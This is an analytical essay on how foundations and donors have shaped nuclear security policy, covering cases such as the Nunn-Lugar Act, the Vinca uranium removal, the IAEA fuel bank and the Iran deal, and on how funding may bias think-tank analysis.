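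Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. Either the Soviet leaders had lost faith in missile defence and would have signed anyway, or some still believed in it and the scientists' warnings were decisive. Rani nevertheless treats Pugwash as a "big win" for Track 2 diplomacy, which one reader found hard to reconcile with those odds. The objection is fair, but even a 50% chance that the warnings were decisive would be a good return on the money spent on some conferences.

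Few records could settle the question. Soviet policymaking was secret, and *Pugwash literature review report* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the private nature of the conferences and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles to research. Rani relied mainly on Evangelista's earlier book *Unarmed Forces*, so much of the case rests on one historian's reading of limited evidence. Rani also chose a famous success, which can show how much such talks might achieve at best but not how often they achieve anything.

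Pugwash's role was to keep people in contact. Rani found no evidence that the participants came up with the limits on missile defence together, since the Americans had worked out the argument beforehand. The two governments also did not use the conferences to exchange information about their plans. The treaty's direct effect was probably small, because neither country was about to build a national defence and the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly. Its main benefit was to make later talks easier.

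### Harvard's study and the Nunn-Lugar Act

The Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991 let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million helping the collapsing Soviet Union move, store and destroy its nuclear and chemical weapons. It is the success that American foundations cite most often, and its sponsors left unusually detailed accounts of how it passed.

| 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | After a failed coup in Moscow, Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, meets President Gorbachev |
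| Late October | Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister for atomic energy, asks American senators for help |
| 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw a $1 billion aid proposal |
| 19 November | Ashton Carter of Harvard briefs Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican |
| 21 November | Carter briefs a larger group of senators, and Harvard releases his team's study |
| 25 November | The Senate passes the Nunn-Lugar amendment |
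| 12 December | President Bush signs it into law |

Nunn and Aspin had wanted to combine help with weapons and humanitarian aid, and many in Congress saw no reason to help an old enemy during an economic downturn at home. Carter's team had spent six months on its study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, which examined what might happen to the weapons if the country broke up. The Carnegie Corporation of New York had paid for the study, and its president, David Hamburg, had arranged the briefing for Nunn and Lugar. Carter told reporters that the Soviets could dismantle only 2,000 weapons a year without American help, so the 15,000 they had to deal with would take at least seven years.

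The administration was not enthusiastic. *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*, a Los Angeles Times report from the day the study came out, cites a White House spokesman who said the administration needed no additional authority or aid for the Soviets that year. The senators went ahead anyway, and most accounts give the Senate vote as 86 to 8. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), an official history by the Pentagon agency that ran the programme, gives it as 84 to 6. Nunn and Lugar called the shift the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had experienced.

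A bill failed, Carter briefed the senators, and twelve days later a similar bill passed easily. Nobody can separate the effect of the briefing from the effects of other changes. Lugar's support had made the bill bipartisan, the sponsors had cut its cost and concentrated on weapons, and senators had heard directly from Soviet visitors. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a review for donors who wanted to know what philanthropy had achieved, notes that several accounts use the failed bill as a sort of control for judging the briefing's effect.

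Nunn was worried about Soviet weapons before he saw the study, and when Carter came to brief the senators, their aides were already working on a similar plan. Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because Congress was about to go into recess and the Soviet Union would dissolve within weeks. Lugar later gave much of the credit to warnings from Russian leaders.

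Other analysts had noticed the danger too. Spring (1991) described it in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, two months before Harvard released its study. He thought Western leaders were using fear of loose weapons to justify preserving a central Soviet authority, so his advice would probably have led to a different law. Heritage also relies on private donors, so without Carnegie's funding Congress would have lost Carter's study but still had some privately funded advice.

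Private money also helped create some of the other influences on the law. Nunn went to Moscow after a participant invited him at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest, and Carnegie and MacArthur supported Aspen's seminars for legislators. Two of the Soviet visitors worked at a Moscow institute that took part in a Carnegie-funded research group. Carter and his colleague William Perry of Stanford already knew both senators from Carnegie-sponsored meetings. Carnegie had been paying for this kind of work since 1983, eight years before anyone needed the law, which is good evidence for Reich's argument that foundations can be patient.

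Official records give the foundations less prominence. According to Harahan, Nunn considered Carter's briefing the major conceptual basis for the Act. Harahan's account of the briefing mentions Harvard but no foundation. The Act begins with Gorbachev's request for Western help and Bush's offer of cooperation.

Nunn is the most important witness to the study's influence, but he is not a detached one, because he later helped found the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which has received money from both Carnegie and MacArthur. However, he and Lugar had already called the briefing decisive in an essay soon after the law passed, years before NTI existed.

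The Nunn-Lugar programme may have prevented a disaster. A CIA list from September 1991, first published in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016), shows 3,429 strategic warheads in Soviet republics outside Russia. In December 1991 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, as many as 250 could escape. No weapon is known to have escaped. Blanton and Savranskaya give the programme much of the credit, but Soviet officers were also guarding the warheads, and Cheney's figure was an illustration rather than a forecast.

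By 2014 the programme had deactivated more than 7,600 strategic warheads. Before it had built up that record, a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that it had done relatively little and was spending money on housing for former Soviet officers. The programme was less successful at moving Soviet weapons experts into civilian work than at destroying weapons, since few of the experts found permanent new jobs. Carter's study deserves some credit for starting the programme, but Pentagon staff and their counterparts in the former Soviet Union carried it out.

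### Two foundations and one law

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) states that the Harvard report "led to the development" of the Act. The MacArthur Foundation writes that evidence from studies it supported "helped generate the will and votes" to pass it. Neither account mentions the other foundation's role.

Carnegie has the stronger claim to credit for the final weeks, because it paid for the study and its president brought Carter to the senators. A Commonwealth Club account credits "primarily" Carnegie among the private funders. But MacArthur had given the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years from 1989, which paid for much of the research on how the two countries might secure weapons together. The W. Alton Jones Foundation supported some of the same research but gets much less credit, perhaps because it later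 left the field and no longer publicises its work.

Both foundations could be telling the truth. If the law needed both Carnegie's briefing and MacArthur's earlier research, each foundation could say that there would have been no law without its work, and adding up their successes would count one law twice. If either foundation's work would have been enough, the law would still have passed without the other's, so neither could claim to have made the difference, even though together they had.

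Economists can divide credit in such cases using the Shapley value, which is the average of what each contributor adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Carnegie and MacArthur would each get half the credit in both of the cases above, and the law would not be counted twice. But the method requires an estimate of what would have happened with every combination of contributors, including Nunn's staff and the Soviet visitors. Historians do not know this, and most of their disagreement is about it.

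Soskis quotes a casebook on foundations that calls it a "gross oversimplification" to trace the Act directly to the grants. The same could be said of other successes, including the New START treaty of 2010. Carnegie's document lists the treaty among the Carnegie Endowment's greatest successes, mainly because Rose Gottemoeller ran the Endowment's Moscow centre before she became the chief American negotiator. Ploughshares also claims credit for the treaty, although President Obama wanted it and Gottemoeller negotiated it as his official.

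Fundraising material can exaggerate such claims even more. Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), an appeal for year-end gifts, says, "We were there for the first test-ban treaties." Ploughshares began in 1981, after the first test ban treaty (1963) and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974).

Grantees and their friends also vouch for one another. A report on NTI by Carnegie Corporation of New York (2011) quotes George Shultz, a former secretary of state, calling NTI "a huge success". Shultz worked closely with NTI on one of its main projects. His praise may well be deserved, but a donor deciding whom to fund would learn more from someone with no part in the work.

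### Removing uranium from Vinca

Before dawn on 22 August 2002, a truck carried highly enriched uranium from the Vinca nuclear institute near Belgrade to the airport, and a plane took it to Russia. Technicians and scientists had waited under guard for about twelve hours, with orders not to call their families (Bleek 2003). There was enough uranium for two bombs or slightly more, and all the governments involved thought terrorists could have stolen it.

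Yugoslavia's old reactor had left behind 2.4 tons of highly radioactive spent fuel, which was a danger to health and the environment but not usable in weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia*, Yugoslavia would not give up the uranium without help with this waste, and NTI said that the State Department had no legal authority to pay for that help. NTI, which Nunn led with the media owner Ted Turner, offered the money.

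Reports from the time differ on what the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) paid for. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NTI would cover most of the $3 million cost of moving the uranium, but UPI (2002) reported that the State Department provided nearly $3 million for the removal, including $2 million from a department nonproliferation fund. UPI's account fits better with NTI's *NTI Commits $5 Million To Help Secure Vulnerable Nuclear Weapons Material* (2002), in which NTI committed "up to" $5 million for the spent fuel and for dismantling the reactor.

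This is a stronger claim of influence than either foundation's claim about Nunn-Lugar, because it rests on a specific obstacle and the money that removed it. NTI's general rule is not to do the government's work, and it said that here it was filling a gap the government could not. Much of the evidence for that gap comes from NTI itself, which weakens the claim. Congress could have changed the law, or another government could have paid, but either would have taken time while the uranium stayed in a poorly guarded building.

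The US State Department gave governments most of the credit for removing highly enriched uranium (HEU) from Serbia. Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002) quotes its description of the operation as an "unprecedented and highly successful cooperative project" by American, Serbian, Yugoslav and Russian officials. These officials did most of the work, but the removal also depended on meeting a condition set by Yugoslavia.

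NTI's $5 million secured the agreement but covered only a small part of the eventual cost of dealing with the waste. Public money paid most of it. In 2008 the project needed another $25 million, according to Scoop's *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead*, and its manager called money from the European Commission "absolutely crucial". The last spent fuel left Serbia in December 2010.

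RFE/RL (2002) reported that perhaps 350 research reactors around the world had used highly enriched uranium, far too many for a private organisation to deal with. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, was planning its next removal in Uzbekistan and had not asked NTI for help. In 2004 the American government set up its own programme for such material, which later helped to finish the work at Vinca.

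### A bank for nuclear fuel

NTI's largest project of this kind began in September 2006, when Nunn offered the IAEA $50 million for a reserve of nuclear fuel. The investor Warren Buffett backed the pledge. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, and a country that fears losing its supplier may decide to enrich its own. The equipment for this can also enrich uranium further, for bombs. An international reserve would give countries another source of fuel if a supplier cut them off for political reasons, and so less reason to build an enrichment plant.

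Buffett's money was conditional on the IAEA approving the reserve and governments contributing another $100 million in cash or uranium within two years. They missed the deadline, and NTI extended it. The United States gave about $50 million, and the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway provided most of the rest. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Kazakhstan agreed to host it, and the last of the reserve's 90 tonnes of uranium arrived in December 2019, thirteen years after the offer.

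The idea was much older than NTI. President Eisenhower had proposed in 1953 that an international agency hold a stock of nuclear material for peaceful use. Russia set up its own reserve of 120 tonnes in 2010, under an agreement with the IAEA and without private money, so some kind of reserve would have existed without NTI. But the IAEA might not have owned one, and a country worried about political pressure has good reason to prefer fuel that doesn't belong to Russia or the United States. The matching condition also gave governments a reason to pay by a certain date.

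The bank's effect on the spread of enrichment is much harder to judge. Success would mean that a government considered building a plant and decided against it, and governments rarely announce such decisions. Iran, the country that worried Western officials most in 2006, already had an enrichment programme and kept it.

Some developing countries distrusted the plan because they feared that rich states would later press them to give up enrichment in exchange for access to the bank. Reich's objection to foundations applies unusually directly to Buffett's part in it, since an American billionaire helped set the terms on which a UN agency took on a new job. But the agency's board could have refused, and governments supplied two-thirds of the money, so the project was under more public control than most foundation projects are.

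### Ploughshares and the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The US Congress then had sixty days to review the agreement. The Ploughshares Fund had been paying for research, meetings and advocacy in favour of a negotiated settlement, and it now helped coordinate the agreement's supporters. As a public charity, it could lobby more freely than private foundations such as Carnegie and MacArthur.

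The controversy began the following May, with a profile in *The New York Times Magazine* of Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser to President Obama. Rhodes told the magazine that the White House had created an "echo chamber" of experts who repeated its case for the deal, and he named Ploughshares among the outside groups it had used. About two weeks later the Associated Press published details of the fund's grants from 2015:

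| Recipient | Grant |
|---|---|
| J Street, a liberal Jewish advocacy group | $576,500 |
| Arms Control Association | $282,500 |
| Brookings Institution | $225,000 |
| Atlantic Council, a think tank | $182,500 |
| National Public Radio (NPR) | $100,000 |

Some of the money for the research groups paid for work on other nuclear subjects. The grant to NPR drew the most criticism because it supported reporting on subjects including Iran's nuclear programme while Ploughshares was campaigning about the same programme. NPR replied that donors had no influence over its coverage. Ploughshares had funded NPR since 2005, long before there was an Iran deal to defend. It had listed the grant in its annual report, but a listener who heard a report on the Iran talks would not have seen that disclosure.

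The grants could still have led to perspective filtering. Ploughshares could make nuclear policy more prominent by paying for coverage of it, and could increase the number of sympathetic experts available to producers by funding several think tanks. Any donor to journalism or policy research has these effects to some extent, so the useful questions are how much of the field one donor funds and whether the audience knows about the funding.

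The campaign's effect on the outcome is doubtful. Obama's officials had been talking to Iran secretly through Oman since 2012, and he had made the agreement one of the main aims of his second term. Opponents in Congress needed a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto, so 34 senators were enough to save the deal. In September, 42 senators voted to block the resolution against it. Even if Ploughshares' grantees had persuaded eight of them, the other 34 would have been enough to sustain a veto.

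Supporters of the fund could reply that the campaign stopped many more Democrats from deserting. This is possible, because opponents were well organised and several Democrats hesitated for weeks. One opposing group, backed by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, planned to spend at least $20 million. But the White House was lobbying the same senators. Rhodes's account suggests that the White House used Ploughshares more than Ploughshares influenced the White House, though he was boasting about his own skill and may not be reliable.

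Other foundations also claim part of the credit. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, MacArthur says that many people whose training it supported later contributed to agreements such as the Iran deal. President Trump withdrew from that deal in May 2018, less than three years after it was reached. By comparison, the Nunn-Lugar programme had bipartisan support from the start, and Congress renewed it for decades.

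### Whether paying and campaigning count as research

One could reasonably object that moving uranium and lobbying senators are not research. NTI could have paid to deal with Yugoslavia's nuclear waste, and J Street could have campaigned for the Iran deal, without doing any research. On this view, Vinca may be a good reason to fund NTI, but it has no bearing on whether foundations should fund studies of nuclear war.

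The best defence of the Vinca operation is that it tested whether Yugoslavia, Russia and the United States would all agree to let private donors cover the costs a government was not allowed to pay. A report could have recommended this arrangement, but it couldn't have shown that all three would accept it. Afterwards a State Department official called the operation an excellent precedent for 24 similar reactors in 16 countries. A small trial like this fits Reich's discovery argument well. The fuel bank fits it less well, because it was a full-scale institution from the beginning and nobody has a good way to measure its results.

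Campaigning can also be defended on the grounds that research often has no effect unless someone takes it to the people in power. Carter recalled of his own work, "We had the study but not yet the audience", and Hamburg arranged the meeting that gave him one. If arranging that meeting counts as part of Carnegie's support for research, it is hard to say exactly where research ends and advocacy begins.

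Carter's team, however, wrote its study before the senators had a bill to promote, and one of his staff later said that Carter had not gone to the meeting to sell a particular programme. J Street received money to support an agreement that already existed, and its donor had chosen the conclusion in advance, as donors to campaigns usually do.

A grant from a donor that is campaigning on the same subject does little harm if everyone can see the connection. Readers know that J Street is an advocacy group and can discount its arguments accordingly. Such a grant is harder for readers to allow for when it goes to Brookings or the Atlantic Council, which present themselves as places where experts reach their own conclusions.

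## Who pays think tanks and what their analysts say about it

Ploughshares gave the Atlantic Council $182,500 in 2015. Defence companies gave it at least $10.2 million between 2019 and 2023, or about $2 million a year, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. Northrop Grumman, the largest donor to American think tanks among these companies, is building the country's next land-based nuclear missile. An analyst whose employer takes Northrop's money may still write honestly about whether the country needs that missile, but outsiders can't see which articles the analyst decided not to write.

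For *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas traced the funding of leading think tanks and interviewed people who had worked for them or given them money. They wanted to see how plausible Craig and Ruzicka's argument was that organisations get money if they support the existing nuclear order and lose it if they don't. Pelopidas told a Quincy Institute panel that nobody in nuclear policy had previously asked how funding affects analysis.

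### The donors of 45 think tanks

Egeland and Pelopidas chose the 45 think tanks that ranked highest in the world for foreign affairs and national security, including Brookings, the Atlantic Council, Chatham House and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. This suited their purpose because journalists and officials listen to these institutes. But it left out smaller ones, some of which may have stayed small because they refuse certain donors.

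They then looked at which funders each think tank acknowledged. They counted a funder as having a vested interest if it was a company that helped make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, or a government that explicitly based its security on nuclear deterrence. Those governments included nuclear-armed states and states protected by an ally's nuclear weapons.

All 45 think tanks had received money from a funder with a vested interest. Nuclear weapons companies had funded 58% of them, governments that rely on deterrence had funded 91%, and both had funded 56%. Those shares correspond to 26, 41 and 25 think tanks, so only 42 received money from at least one of the two sources. Either the other three qualified in some other way or one of the shares is slightly wrong, but in both cases nearly all the think tanks had stakeholder funding.

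The donor lists have gaps. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, an essay for general readers, Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge that most think tanks don't disclose the exact size of donations, and that some in the sample get only a small part of their budget from these funders. Missing names hardly matter, since every think tank already has at least one such donor. But when the amounts are missing, a think tank that would close without a defence ministry's grant counts the same as one that could easily do without it.

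The definition is also very broad. Chatham House lists the British foreign ministry and Global Affairs Canada among its top institutional funders for the year to March 2025. Britain has nuclear weapons and Canada relies on its allies' weapons, so both would count, even if they paid for research on trade. *Leading British think tanks among those compromised by nuclear weapons firms funding*, from CND, a British campaign against nuclear weapons, names Boeing, Airbus and Rolls-Royce among the companies that gave to British think tanks in the sample. All three also do a great deal of civil business.

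Pelopidas applies a narrower test to his own programme, which refuses money from the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states but not from every government with a nuclear-armed ally. The European Research Council, an EU body, paid for the research. France has nuclear weapons and most other EU countries are in NATO, so a strict reader could say this study also had stakeholder funding. If so, the funding evidently did not stop Egeland and Pelopidas from criticising people who defend deterrence. The broad definition helps to show how hard such money is to avoid, but it makes the figure of 45 out of 45 a poor measure of pressure on analysts.

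### What analysts and grant managers said

The interviews are better evidence of pressure. Egeland and Pelopidas spoke to nine current or former analysts and four people who manage funders' grants. They concluded that money affects analysis through censorship, self-censorship and perspective filtering.

Outright censorship was rare. One analyst described a project that ended after a major funder intervened. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) recounts two other cases from the interviews. At one institute, managers told analysts to leave out "government militarism" and write about terrorists. Another think tank, which had done a lot of critical work on nuclear deterrence, went bankrupt when a nuclear umbrella state abruptly withdrew its money. A former employee was sure the reason was political.

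The bankruptcy is the most serious of these cases, because researchers who cannot survive a funder's displeasure are unlikely to keep their other freedoms for long. Outsiders cannot check the account because the witness is anonymous, and governments also cancel grants to save money or when a new minister has other interests.

Self-censorship was much more common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and all thought it a serious problem in the field. Several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. One former analyst described their think tank's output as "a kind of propaganda". A grant manager confirmed that the analysts had reason to worry, since a "very disloyal" recipient would know the next grant was at risk.

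A grant manager at a company that helps produce nuclear weapon systems said that it gave to think tanks to improve its "brand", and hoped they would think twice before saying anything that might harm it. The manager had little interest in their research and would have gone elsewhere for solid analysis. A donor like this does not need to read drafts, because analysts may avoid criticising its products anyway. The think tank could still truthfully say that the company had never interfered.

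Nine analysts are too few to show how common self-censorship is. Egeland and Pelopidas found their interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each person suggests others. This is a sensible way to reach people who could lose work by talking openly, but analysts who resent their funders probably know others who feel the same. Later accounts have also exaggerated the evidence. Quincy Institute researchers wrote that the study used interviews with "dozens" of people, when there were thirteen. Responsible Statecraft, Quincy's magazine, reported that "nearly all" analysts censored themselves, although Egeland and Pelopidas wrote "most".

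Interviews can also miss influence. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, a study of medical research agendas, cites the sociologists Kleinman and Vallas's observation that researchers may be unaware of outside influences on what they study. Analysts who never wanted to question deterrence would not report censoring themselves, even if funders had influenced what they study.

Egeland and Pelopidas go further in their advice than thirteen interviews can justify. Responsible Statecraft quotes their article as saying that people should think of institutes that take large donations from vested interests as "communications or public relations operations". In their essay for general readers, they write that they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks, and that close relations with governments or companies can help with some questions. This milder view fits their evidence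 better. They worry mainly about how funding shapes the whole community of analysts, and an individual report can be excellent even if that community is too narrow.

### How a funder can change a debate without changing a text

Perspective filtering, which they consider their most important finding, affects that whole community. In an invented example, researchers send a funder 100 proposals, 40 of which question nuclear deterrence. The funder backs 4 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60. Proposals that question deterrence therefore fall from 40% of those submitted to about 18% of those funded.

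| | Question deterrence | Do not | Share that questions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Funded projects | 4 | 18 | 18% |

The critical share falls from 40% to 18%, even though the funder has not changed anyone's work and all 22 researchers can publish what they believe. If applicants respond by submitting 100 new proposals that resemble the funded projects, about 18 will question deterrence. With the same preferences, the funder will back roughly 2 of these and 25 of the others, and the critical share will fall to about 7%.

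A funder with the opposite preference could undo this, which is the argument for pluralism. If it backed three in ten of the original critical proposals and one in ten of the others, it would add 12 critical projects and 6 others. Together, the two funders would support 16 critical projects out of 40, returning the critical share to 40%. But if the second funder had only a tenth of the money needed for its 18 projects, the critical share would rise from 18% to just 22%. According to Egeland and Pelopidas, money from donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons is "minuscule" next to money from those with a stake in keeping them.

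An unbiased funder could produce the same figures. If the critical proposals were weaker, an impartial panel might also back one in ten of them. Distinguishing bias from careful selection would require someone to grade the rejected applications without knowing their conclusions, and Egeland and Pelopidas did not have those applications. The closest evidence in the archives is MacArthur's response to Reppy and Kelleher, whose project on disarmament became a project on small arsenals before they received any money.

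Hiring can filter people in the same way, and when many sincere experts agree, readers may take this as a sign that the evidence is strong.

### The missing comparison with private donors

Every think tank in the sample had stakeholder funding, so Egeland and Pelopidas could not compare them with think tanks that had none. Analysts who depend entirely on foundations may censor themselves just as much. Egeland and Pelopidas also did not examine donors who oppose nuclear weapons. An analyst on a Ploughshares grant who became convinced that the United States needed a new missile would presumably also worry about the next grant. The study therefore cannot show that foundation money leaves researchers freer than a weapons company's money does.

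A little evidence comes from leaked emails, which showed that the Atlantic Council had let the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates comment on a draft report about American policy towards Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes and kept her main argument. Barry Pavel, who ran the centre responsible, told the news site The Intercept that companies, governments and individuals gave such comments, but that foundations "don't really weigh in like that". He had good reason to know, but he was also defending his institute. A foundation that settles the subject before it makes a grant also has less reason to comment on the draft.

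Quincy Institute researchers describe a more direct case from 2016, when the Center for a New American Security received $250,000 for a private study of whether the Emirates should join the Missile Technology Control Regime. This informal agreement had hindered Emirati plans to import drones. The ambassador wrote that the report would help push the debate "in the right direction". Leaked emails are stronger evidence than anonymous interviews that a particular event took place, but they are poor evidence of how often such events happen, because leaks are rare and leakers choose what to release.

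Quincy's researchers call such cases rare and perspective filtering far more common, but their example of filtering doesn't fit the term. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the Center for American Progress, which had previously received over $500,000 a year from the Emirates, a Saudi ally, drafted a statement that called for consequences for Saudi Arabia. Staff exchanged emails, and the final statement asked only for more steps to "reassess" the relationship. Staff changed the text, so if they did it because of donors, this was self-censorship.

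### Quincy's figures

The Quincy Institute launched its Think Tank Funding Tracker in early 2025 to compile records of the donations that 50 leading American think tanks had disclosed over five years.

| Source of money, 2019–2023 | Total | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| US government | At least $1.49 billion | RAND (over $1.4 billion) |
| Foreign governments | Over $110 million | Atlantic Council ($20.8 million), Brookings ($17.1 million) |
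| Large defence companies | Over $34.7 million | Atlantic Council ($10.2 million), CNAS ($6.6 million) |
| Foundations and individuals | Not counted | |

The real totals are higher, because 18 of the 50 think tanks disclose no donors and the tracker uses the bottom of the range when a think tank gives only a range. Estimates also differ between sources. The tracker shows $4.1 million from defence companies over five years for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, but the Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023) put the figure at no less than $2.2 million in a single year.

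Quincy Institute researchers left foundations and individuals out of the database because they lacked the resources to include them and because they wanted to expose a militarised foreign policy that benefits defence companies and many foreign governments. These are fair reasons, but readers cannot use the database to learn whether private donors have more influence than the donors it covers.

The gap matters more because Quincy depends on private money. The Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 68% of its support as coming from individuals and 32% from foundations, with none from weapons makers or governments. Its largest donors in 2024 included Stand Together Trust, part of Charles Koch's network. The Carnegie Corporation, the Ford Foundation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund each gave between $250,000 and $499,999, and Ploughshares gave less. Quincy's chairman, Stephen Heintz,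 is president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. A database of conflicts of interest would obviously include a comparable case in which a weapons company's chief executive chaired a think tank that his company funded.

Quincy's donors mostly want a less interventionist foreign policy, and so do its analysts. The arrangement looks much like perspective filtering, although the donors don't stand to profit as Northrop would from a new missile. Quincy also publishes its donors' names, down to people who gave a few dollars. But one of its three largest donors appears only as the Lorien Fund, a donor-advised fund at Fidelity Charitable, which is an account that lets people give without using their own names.

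In March 2026 the Quincy Institute extended its Think Tank Funding Tracker to 75 think tanks. It found that they had received over $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from defence companies in 2024, while about 40% disclosed no donors. The United States had gone to war with Iran two weeks earlier, and the institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) suggested that this money might explain why so many think tanks supported the war.

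This claim goes well beyond the data. The press release names the American Enterprise Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy among the war's supporters. None of the three discloses its donors, so the totals do not include their funding. Quincy Institute researchers had themselves reported that the American Enterprise Institute and the Washington Institute have policies against taking foreign government money. They had also written that nothing in the tracker implied causation.

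### Who the newspapers quoted on Ukraine

For a 2023 study, Quincy staff searched *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from March 2022 to January 2023 for mentions of 33 foreign policy think tanks in articles about American military support for Ukraine. Of the 1,247 mentions they found, 1,064 (85%) were of think tanks that received money from the Pentagon or its contractors. These think tanks were mentioned seven times as often as think tanks known to have no such funding.

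The ratio sounds less dramatic next to the number of think tanks in each group.

| | Think tanks | Mentions | Average per think tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence money | 21 | 1,064 | 51 |
| No defence money | 6 | 147 | 25 |
| Donors unknown | 6 | 36 | 6 |

Of the 27 think tanks with known donors, 78% take defence money, and these received 88% of the journalists' mentions. The difference is real but modest, and two organisations have a large effect on it. Human Rights Watch received 118 of the 147 mentions of the six think tanks that take no defence money. The Carnegie Endowment, with 109 mentions, is in the group with defence money even though such money makes up less than 1% of its funding.

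Quincy's staff also read recent publications from the ten highest-ranked think tanks. They found that those relying heavily on defence money were more supportive of sending weapons to Ukraine. The Carnegie Endowment wrote mostly about Russian politics. Quincy's staff described the link between funding and support for sending weapons as a correlation. Many Americans who received no defence money also wanted to arm Ukraine, and a company could be giving to think tanks that already agreed with it. Quincy was arguing for a compromise settlement, so readers with no position on the war would have been better judges of what the publications recommended.

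Their most solid finding, which is also easier to check, is that none of the press mentions they examined disclosed that a think tank recommending more weapons took money from weapons makers.

### Why drug trials give better evidence

Medical researchers know much more about the effects of funding because drug trials are easier to compare than policy reports. Most trials declare who paid for them, and many measure the same outcomes. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials. They concluded that trials of a drug or device come out more favourably when its manufacturer pays, and that standard measures of trial quality do not explain the difference.

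Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to do well. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, a competitor's drug, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs in the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

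Oostrom traced the effect of sponsorship mainly to publication bias, as trials that favoured the manufacturer's drug were more likely to be published. Sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar patients, doses and lengths. From 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and the effect of sponsorship became smaller.

Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs, which removed the effect of companies choosing promising ones. Nobody can do the same for nuclear policy, because two think tanks with different donors rarely study the same question in the same way, and no agreed measurement shows which of them was right about deterrence. Even if such a comparison were possible, it would remove the effect of donors choosing people and questions, which is the influence that Egeland and Pelopidas most want to measure.

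Think tanks could still adopt registration by listing every funded study when it begins. Outsiders could then see which studies were never published. The list would show cancelled projects like the one that one of the analysts described, but not proposals that no one had funded.

Medical evidence about research agendas is weaker and closer to what exists for nuclear policy. *The Science for Profit Model* describes how companies pay for sound research whose focus makes it certain to be "safe" for them. For example, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a survey of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health and only 10% at highly processed food. All these projects could be accurate and still leave the public with the wrong idea of what makes people ill.

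Researchers disagree about how far industry has skewed academic agendas overall. The best evidence comes from companies' own files. *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* mentions a review of 36 studies on sponsorship and agendas. Seven of those studies used internal industry documents and uncovered tactics for reshaping whole areas of research. Evangelista found comparable letters in foundation archives. Egeland and Pelopidas had to rely on what grant managers chose to tell them about weapons companies' motives.

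### Disclosure and refusal

A think tank can respond to concerns about its funding by publishing its donors' names or by refusing certain donors. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which produces widely used figures on arsenals and arms sales, discloses its funders. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* refuses money from funders with a stake in nuclear weapons. SIPRI's policy gives it a larger choice of donors but leaves readers to judge whether the money influences its work. Readers of the *Bulletin* have less to judge because its editors have no such donor to offend.

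SIPRI's case also shows that a donor's interests can change. The Swedish government has long paid a large part of SIPRI's budget. When Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, it came under its allies' nuclear umbrella. By Egeland and Pelopidas's definition, its unobjectionable grant then became stakeholder funding, though nothing had changed at SIPRI. Under a policy of refusing such funding, the institute would have immediately lost its main funder, whereas disclosure lets readers take the change into account.

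Disclosure is only useful if it is detailed. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, almost always lists exact amounts. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) groups donors into bands by amount, and its top band of $1 million or more includes the Emirati embassy, the Pentagon, the Rockefeller Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Because that band has no upper limit, readers can't tell whether one of these donors gave five times as much as another.

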